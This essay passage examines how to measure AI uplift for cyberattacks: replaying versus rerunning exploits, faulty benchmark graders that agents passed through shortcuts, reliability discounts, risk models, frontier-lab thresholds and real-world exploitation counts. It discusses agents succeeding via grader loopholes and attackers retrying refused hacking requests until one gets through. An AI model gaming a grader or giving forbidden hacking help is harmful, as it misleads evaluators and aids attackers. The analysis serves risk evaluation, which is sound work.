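The address-change study shows how easily a rerun can be confused with a replay. Ondřej and colleagues describe their language-model agent as frozen because its weights didn't change during the test. But the agent could look at the new network and choose different actions, so its 95% came from a rerun. Repeating the moves that had won on an earlier version of the network would have been a replay, and would presumably have failed as soon as a move needed an address that no longer existed.

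A report on replays should identify the exploit, for example with a cryptographic fingerprint. Some exploits need inputs such as the target's address, so the testers should list the permitted inputs before they start. The report should also state how often the exploit works on the machine it was built for, how many times the testers ran it on each new machine, and how they confirmed that each one was vulnerable.

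A rerun depends on the agent as well as the environment. The report should therefore name the model and the software around it, and give the spending limit, the time limit, the number of attempts and the number of runs that stopped at a limit. It should also list what the agent could see, including any source code, earlier exploit or notes, and record whether a person helped.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) shows why these details matter. It compared an older hacking system running Kimi K2.5 with a newer one running Claude Opus 4.8. The newer system broke into all three test machines, while the older one finished only one. The model, the surrounding software, the degree of autonomy and the handling of memory all changed together, so the researchers say they can describe the trend but not explain it. Both systems may also have been exposed to published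 solutions for the three machines.

Ideally, testers would both replay the original exploit and rerun the AI on the same set of environments. If replaying the exploit works on 20 of 100 machines and rerunning the AI works on 70, the 20 is closer to what an attacker could do without a copy of the target, and the 70 is closer to what an attacker could do with one.

### Which runs should count

A well-chosen set of environments is little help if some of them are broken. The institutes searched the records of failed Intercode attempts for signs of faults in the test machines and found such signs in 13% of the stronger model's failures and 40% of the weaker model's. One task had the wrong file name in its instructions, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

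Those faults could have changed which model looked better. The models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts. If every failure that showed signs of a fault had instead been a success, the rates would have been about 72% and 74%. That is an extreme assumption, because the search for faults was crude and Seah and colleagues think a better model could often have worked around them.

Lovelace and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of something other than the agent's reasoning, such as a crashed target. They also excluded runs in which the provider refused to help or the budget ran out while the agent was still making progress. That makes sense for a study of how well agents reason, but an attacker with the same provider and budget would have failed too. Reports should give the success rate with and without such runs.

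Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make a similar point about budgets. A tight token limit makes the score inaccurate if a test is meant to show how capable an agent can be. If the test is meant to measure the agent at that budget, the score may be accurate but a poor guide to how the agent would perform with a larger one. They recommend that testers decide which conclusion a test should support before they examine its records. They also want testers to record everything the agent received, each step it took, and how the grader reached its decision, because a pass or fail alone can't show why the agent succeeded.

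CVE-Bench's grader gave credit for one kind of database attack if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. In another kind of task, agents were supposed to make the web application contact a server, but they could contact it directly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report that fixing the first problem lowered success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points, and fixing the second lowered them by up to 10.

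Those figures probably don't apply to the whole benchmark. According to Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, the fixes affected nine tasks and three tasks, which are worth only 22.5 and 7.5 points on a 40-task benchmark. The reported drops may be larger because they refer to a subset of the tasks, or because other results changed between runs. Either way, subtracting 32.5 points from GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% would be a mistake, even though OpenAI used the original version with these errors. If all 12 affected tasks were among the 34 it attempted, and it passed every one of them falsely, its score would still be about 55%.

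The general rule comes from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* A score is evidence of a capability only if an agent needs that capability to succeed. They measure the effect of a shortcut as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it,

ideally by running the same task again with the shortcut closed. In the paired comparisons they could make, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked at 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks, mostly outside security, and the paired cases were ones where they had found a shortcut, so this isn't the typical error in a benchmark score.

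Testers can apply the same subtraction to environments. If a test machine has a leftover file that real machines lack, they can remove it and run the test again to see how much of the agent's score depended on it. Shao and colleagues stress that a shortcut doesn't invalidate a result if the agent never used it, which testers can check only if they kept records of the run.

### Cost and the case for worst-case tests

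Broad sampling takes a lot of work. Each CVE-Bench task took a person 5 to 24 hours to set up and exploit, or between 200 and 960 hours for all 40. Testing each flaw in ten environments would take ten times as long if every environment took as long as the first, but additional ones should usually take less time because the testers already understand the flaw.

The design effect can help testers decide how to divide a fixed amount of time between flaws and environments. Suppose each new flaw takes nine hours, plus one hour for each environment, and ρ is 0.5. In 120 hours, testers could try 12 flaws in one environment each, which gives 12 independent results. They could also try ten flaws in three environments each, which gives 30 results, equivalent to 15 independent ones. Six flaws in ten environments each would take almost as long and give the equivalent of only 11. Trying each flaw in a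 modest number of environments is therefore the best use of the time, and it also shows how much results vary between environments.

A stronger objection is that safety decisions shouldn't depend on averages. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model could enable a serious attack, and an average success rate of 26% can include a group of servers where the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Worst-case tests are also cheaper. If a capable agent with a generous budget fails even with the defences off and access to the source code, the company has little reason to pay for tests on harder targets.

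This is a good argument for starting with worst-case tests. But a success is less informative than a failure, because the agent might succeed nearly everywhere or only on machines that almost nobody runs, and these call for different responses. Current models already succeed in many favourable environments, so tests that use only such environments will increasingly fail to distinguish between models or show which defences still help.

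The worst result also depends on how thoroughly the testers searched. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of success in each environment, testers who try 20 environments have a 64% chance of seeing at least one success. Testers who report a worst case should therefore state how many environments they tried and how they searched for it.

A company could start by testing the agent in conditions that favour it, and stop if it fails. If the agent succeeds, the company could test a stratified sample of environments, putting extra effort into those where an attack would do the most damage. It would sample broadly only when a decision depends on how common the vulnerable environments are. It should still use the worst-case result when a single successful attack would be intolerable, because an attacker who can choose the target may succeed even if the average success rate is low.

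## How uplift estimates should count unreliable exploits

A tester who tries an exploit on a representative sample of environments might find that it works on 30% of the machines an attacker could target. To estimate uplift, the tester also needs to know what the attacker would do about the other 70% and what the same attacker could have done without AI.

### Where unreliability enters the estimate

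Suppose an AI agent has written an exploit for Larch, the imaginary file server, that has a 30% chance of working on a live server. Most obviously, this unreliability limits an attacker who tries the exploit once on one server to a 30% chance of success.

Because an attacker pays for development only once, low reliability raises the cost per victim less than it raises the number of attempts. Suppose an exploit works 30% of the time and cost $1,692 to develop, the average in Shehada and Qian's Android study, and that finding a server and delivering the exploit costs another $10 each time. An attacker who wants 50 victims needs about 167 attempts and pays $67 per victim, compared with $44 for a perfectly reliable exploit. The unreliable exploit takes more than three times as many attempts but costs only about 50% more per victim.

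Unreliability also affects who can use the exploit. If the agent can't diagnose its own failures, as Forescout's often couldn't, an expert still gets a useful exploit but a novice may get nothing.

While an attacker repairs an unreliable exploit, owners are patching their servers. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that the median time to patch was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 review of data breaches. If half of Larch's owners patch within 43 days, at a steady rate, 89% of servers are still vulnerable after a week of repairs and 62% after a month. Real patching is less even, and some targets stay open far longer, since organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

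Finally, an exploit that works on only one common build limits how many targets an attacker can reach. If 30% of servers run that build, an attacker with 10,000 possible targets can use the exploit on only 3,000 of them without adapting it.

These effects overlap, so an estimator shouldn't apply a separate discount for each. Someone who cuts both the number of reachable servers and the chance of success on each to 30% will predict 900 break-ins instead of 3,000.

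### Pricing the stages of an attack

Google DeepMind published one of the first general methods for turning test results into a measure of risk. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. They divide an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the victim to achieving the attacker's final goal. Then they identify the stages that are hardest for attackers, called bottlenecks, and test whether AI reduces the time, money or skill those stages require.

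Four proposed measures of uplift are how long the AI takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task on several targets. Brittle exploits could affect all four. The last comes closest to measuring whether an exploit works on other targets or can be adapted to them.

Breaking an attack's cost into stages shows when unreliability matters. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 without AI, including $80,000 for writing the exploit. If an agent writes exploits for $2,000 each but the attacker has to buy five to get one that works, the total still falls to $30,000. If exploit writing was only $10,000 of the original cost, buying five exploits saves nothing.

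The method is more informative than the published results. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, allowing 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11, and its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and similar skills but only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Converting these solve rates into costs requires knowing what each failure costs. The model is also far behind current ones, which dates the scores much more than the method.

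### Multiplying the parts of a risk

A more complete model comes from a team led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly losses from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind they calculate

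expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They then estimate how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could solve progressively harder benchmark tasks. Efficacy uplift is their term for the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks, and multiplying the two gives the change in successful attacks. If an unreliable exploit halves the chance that each attack succeeds but lets attackers launch ten times as many, successful attacks rise fivefold. Someone who measured only the chance of success would wrongly conclude that AI had made attackers weaker.

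Murray and colleagues break each attack into necessary steps, such as getting in and moving through the network, and multiply the steps' chances of success. A discount on the exploit therefore passes straight through to the whole attack, unless the attacker has another way to complete the same step. For two independent routes A and B, the risk model uses

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

An attacker with a 50% chance of getting in with a stolen password and a 30% chance with an exploit has a 65% chance using both. A perfectly reliable exploit would raise that to 100%. The unreliable exploit therefore gives the attacker 65% of the chance of getting in that a perfect one would, although it works only 30% of the time. It increases the attacker's chance by a factor of only 1.3, because the password alone already gave a 50% chance.

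When an attacker performs a step several times, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single probability of success covering all the attempts. An exploit that works 30% of the time and can safely be tried ten times would get nearly the same number as one that works 97% of the time on the first attempt. This is fine if failures have no consequences, but their risk model treats each step as a simple success or failure, so it can't represent an attacker who gets in on the fourth try after alerting the defenders on the first three. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also leave out any changes defenders might make in response to AI.

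The risk model's measure of AI capability can also underrate unreliable AIs. Murray and colleagues define an AI's level by the hardest benchmark task it can complete in a single try. An AI that solves that task one time in five would have only a 20% chance of getting credit for it, though an attacker with a private test machine could use it almost as well as a more consistent AI. The model also allows a spread of possible levels instead of one, which would better represent an inconsistent AI.

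The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss for seven of the nine kinds of attack. Estimated losses fell for the other two, espionage by top-level state groups and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason given was that unreliable tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. The evidence for this is weak, because AI-simulated experts produced those estimates, and Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how the simulated experts reported uncertainty. Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and expected much more uplift there than the simulated experts did.

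The number of attacks per attacker was never the largest source of change. The simulated experts thought that the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure would limit it. This is compatible with the idea that AI's main advantage is being able to try again, because the retries Heelan describes happen on the attacker's own machines, where they don't count as attacks in this risk model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The model's structure is more useful, since someone who disagrees with an estimate can change one part and see how much the result changes.

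### What the companies' thresholds require

AI companies have to decide how much protection a model needs without knowing most of these quantities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

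Both conditions require hardened targets, but neither sets a success rate. The first requires "functional" exploits, which have to work but needn't work every time or on a second machine. Leaving out a success rate seems reasonable for exploits an attacker can develop in private, because a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts can still supply one that works. The omission is harder to defend for the second condition, because an attacker can't hide 19 failed attempts on a victim's network.

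On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold for the Critical level, a result it had earlier said it could not rule out. Previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated only High. The evidence included the V8 tests and the browser exploit that Astra had to adapt to the official release. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system without expert guidance, and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. In another test, on software like that used in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

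The browser and operating-system results are good evidence that Astra can exploit hardened software. They give little indication of how often it would succeed, because OpenAI describes two successes and gives no count of failed attempts. Two successes also may not amount to "many" hardened systems, particularly as Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, because waiting for a precise success rate would have meant releasing the model with weaker safeguards in the meantime. But "Critical" does not mean that an attacker with Astra would usually succeed.

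In one of Irregular's tests, the gap between Astra and Sol depended on how failures were counted. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios and Sol on six, which makes Astra look 1.5 times as good. Averaged over all attempts, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%, which makes Astra look 2.2 times as good. The first comparison suits an attacker who can keep trying, and the second suits one who gets a single attempt.

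These results describe what the model can do when it complies with requests, which it won't do for every attacker. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Murray and colleagues suggest including the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access as another factor in the risk. Retrying affects this chance too. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten different attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. However, a single answer is far from a finished exploit, and OpenAI may block the account first.

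Anthropic takes a quite different approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company assesses and reports severe risks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the policy doesn't include cyberattacks among its four threat models or give them a threshold or formal rating, although they drove more of the changes in that month's risk report than anything else. The company's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* lists tests of cybersecurity skills separately from tests under the policy. A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company as saying the policy's requirements were not why it withheld a model from general release.

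Anthropic limited direct use of Claude Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it had vetted, and offered everyone else the same model with stronger safeguards. This lets the company respond to worrying evidence without first deciding what counts as a reliable exploit. But outsiders can't check whether a new model has crossed a threshold, or whether a success on an undefended machine would count towards it. OpenAI's threshold is easier to check, but people could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model meets it.

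### Three attackers with the same exploit

Suppose three attackers get the Larch exploit, which has a 30% chance of working on the first attempt against any server. The first is a criminal group that wants 50 victims and doesn't care which of 1,000 servers they come from. The second is a novice who wants to break into one particular company and will be locked out after one failure. The third is a skilled team that also wants one company but can build a copy of its server and spend a week repairing the exploit.

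After the repair, the team's exploit works 90% of the time. The company has an 11% chance of installing the patch during that week, so the team's overall chance of success is 0.89 × 0.90, or about 80%. The figures for what each attacker could do without AI are also invented.

| Attacker | Perfect exploit | 30% exploit | Share kept | Without AI | Uplift ratio with 30% exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
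| Criminal group | 50 victims | 50 victims | 100% | 40 victims | 1.25 |
| Novice with one chance | 100% | 30% | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Skilled team | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |

The fourth column gives the correct multiplier for unreliability, which ranges from 30% to 100% (no discount). Applying 30% to everyone would predict 15 victims for the criminal group instead of 50. Applying the average of the three, 70%, would more than double the novice's estimated chance of getting in.

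The novice loses the most to unreliability but still gets by far the largest uplift ratio, because the novice could do so little without AI. The team breaks in far more often, but would usually have done so without AI. Uplift can therefore be large even after a large discount for unreliability, and anyone arguing that brittle exploits don't matter has to say what the attacker would have done without them. The gap between the novice and the team is much smaller in absolute terms, with AI adding 28 percentage points to the novice's chance of breaking in and 20 to the team's.

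The discounts also depend on the circumstances. If a security company recognises the criminals' exploit after 100 attempts and blocks it everywhere, the criminals get about 30 victims. A perfect exploit would have got them all 50 before anyone reacted, so their share falls from 100% to 60%. If the skilled team needs a month instead of a week for the repair, its chance falls from 80% to 55%. That is slightly less than it had without AI, so a sensible team would use its own exploit.

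Better agents may also let novices do nearly as well as the skilled team. Shehada and Qian's agent did most of its repairs without advice, often for less than $40, so a novice who can get a copy of the target might no longer need an expert. A novice with only one attempt and no copy would gain much less. An estimator should therefore tie any discount to a particular AI model and kind of target, and revise it when a better model comes out.

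It would be better to publish how often the exploit works on a suitable machine, how many targets are suitable, and how much time, money and skill it takes to repair the exploit, rather than a single discounted number. Readers could then calculate the uplift for the attackers they worry about. A total for society would add up these results, weighted by how many attackers of each kind there are and how much damage each could do. We don't have good data on either, and a single discount would hide that uncertainty.

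### What attackers have exploited so far

If AI already gave attackers a very large uplift, we might expect to see it in records of real attacks. The best count so far covers vulnerabilities that AI helped discover. In July 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined a list of vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to Anthropic with data from a Berkeley research project, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

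The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of flaws that attackers went on to use. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly recorded as exploited in those six months, including old ones, divided by the number published in the same period. The two methods can give very different results. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, equal to about 2% of the more than 40,000 published that year. But only 422 of the 884 were 2025 vulnerabilities, so BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026) gives a rate of about 1%.

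On the fairer comparison, attackers may have exploited AI-discovered vulnerabilities slightly more often than others. But 14 cases are too few to tell, since the 95% confidence interval for the 1.3% exploitation rate runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The rate for Anthropic's Project Glasswing is even less certain, because attackers had exploited only one of the project's 126 published vulnerabilities.

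Garrity concludes that the evidence so far shows a "real but modest" impact and that people have overhyped AI's abilities. The data supports this for AI-discovered flaws, though it doesn't record who or what wrote the exploits. For attacks in general, it supports a weaker conclusion, that there is no sign of attackers using AI to exploit most new flaws as soon as they appear. The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% from the previous half-year, while the number published rose by 45%. About 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within 31 days of publication, nearly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

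However, this count includes each vulnerability once, whether attackers use it against ten machines or ten thousand. An agent that adapted one exploit to hundreds of slightly different servers could greatly increase the number of victims without raising the count. Easy adaptation would produce this kind of uplift, and we would need counts of attacks or victims to see it.

The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, which also appears to suggest faster attacks. AI could be part of the reason for the drop, but so could the surge in new vulnerabilities. When a larger share of known vulnerabilities is recent, the ones attackers use will tend to be newer, even if no one is writing exploits any faster.

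Little of the evidence on brittleness concerns the software attackers most often exploit. Poireault reports that 163 of the 495 newly exploited flaws on the list were in website management systems and only 44 were in operating systems. Many of the website flaws were in WordPress add-ons. Web exploits mostly depend less on memory layout than browser and kernel exploits do, so a discount for unreliability based on the best-known browser and kernel tests could be badly wrong for the most common kind of target.

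### AI-written exploits in real attacks

Direct evidence that attackers use AI-written exploits is much rarer. In May 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to Forescout. This rules out the strongest sceptical view, that such exploits are useful only in laboratories. But it doesn't show how reliable they are, because the attacker might have succeeded on the first attempt or after a hundred failures, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

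In November 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to study security fixes and produce exploits from them. Researchers had already shown that agents can do this, so the discovery mainly shows that someone outside the published research thought it worth automating. The tool's design is weaker evidence of uplift than its results would be. To include it in an uplift estimate, we would want to know how many of its exploits worked, on which versions, and how many days after each fix they were ready.

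Earlier reports found that attackers used AI mostly for simpler tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts by people in over 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks. Their examples include researching published vulnerabilities, writing more convincing scam emails and fixing scripts. They also list router exploitation, but most of the examples don't involve writing exploits. These cases date from before agents could write difficult exploits, so they are useful as a baseline but a poor guide to late 2026.

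There is plenty of evidence that some AI-written exploits don't work. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025. It linked much of the growth since the previous year to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or did nothing. Neither this count nor VulnCheck's reviews after the React2Shell disclosure give the failure rate of AI-written exploits. Measuring that rate would require identifying all the exploits AI wrote, including those that work, and testing them on suitable machines.

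Public exploits are also a biased sample of what attackers have. Someone who posts code within hours of a disclosure may care more about attention than about whether the code works, while a criminal with a working exploit has a reason to keep it private. About a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the attackers evidently had unpublished ones. Poor public code might therefore mean that AI is bad at writing exploits, or that people with good exploits don't share them.

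### Why there might be so few known cases

Attackers may be trying AI-written exploits and failing because real servers differ from their test machines. This brittleness could be one reason there are no known cases of successful attacks using them. If so, we should see many failed attempts, including crashes and exploits aimed at the wrong software version. Records of successful attacks leave out failed attempts, so the absence of known cases doesn't show that attackers tried these exploits and failed.

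Attackers may also not need AI-written exploits. Verizon found that exploiting known vulnerabilities was the most common way into a network, accounting for 31% of breaches, and many owners hadn't installed the fixes. An attacker who can get in with a free exploit from last year has little reason to pay for a new one. Some industrial equipment is also easy to get into. Forescout points to recent disruption at US water facilities, where attackers reached controllers exposed to the internet without a sophisticated exploit. If this is the main explanation, even perfectly reliable AI-written exploits could add little uplift until owners close the easier routes.

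Delay could also explain much of why so few cases are known. Attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication, and others may take months more to discover the attack. Suppose the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws had been public for 40 days on average when Garrity counted them, and half of all eventual exploitation happens within 80 days. If exploitation proceeds at a steady rate, only about 30% of it would have happened by then, and the 14 known cases would eventually become nearly 50. The most capable models are newer still, with Astra released in September, two months after the count.

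Finally, investigators may not recognise that AI wrote an exploit. The finished code may contain no sign of its author, and a person may have edited it. If investigators can identify AI authorship in only one case in 20, we would expect about 20 AI-written attacks to produce one confirmed case. Investigators can also wrongly attribute an exploit to AI, because a person's code may look machine-written, or a criminal may have used AI only to tidy it up.

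I think delay and lack of need probably explain more of the low count than brittleness does, since the best models are so new and attackers have so many old flaws to choose from.

 But nobody has measured any of the four, and they could all be true at once.

Better records of failed attacks would help to tell these explanations apart. VulnCheck already runs real vulnerable machines on the internet, which it calls canaries, and saw attacks on them using 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Researchers could set up canaries with the same flaw but different versions and settings, then record every attempt. Many failed attempts on the less common versions and settings would suggest brittleness, while many attempts with old exploits and few with new ones would suggest that attackers don't need anything better. If delay is the main reason, attempts with new exploits should increase over the following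 months. Canaries would help less with attribution. Investigators would need other evidence for that, such as an attacker's tools or an AI company's records of what its model wrote.
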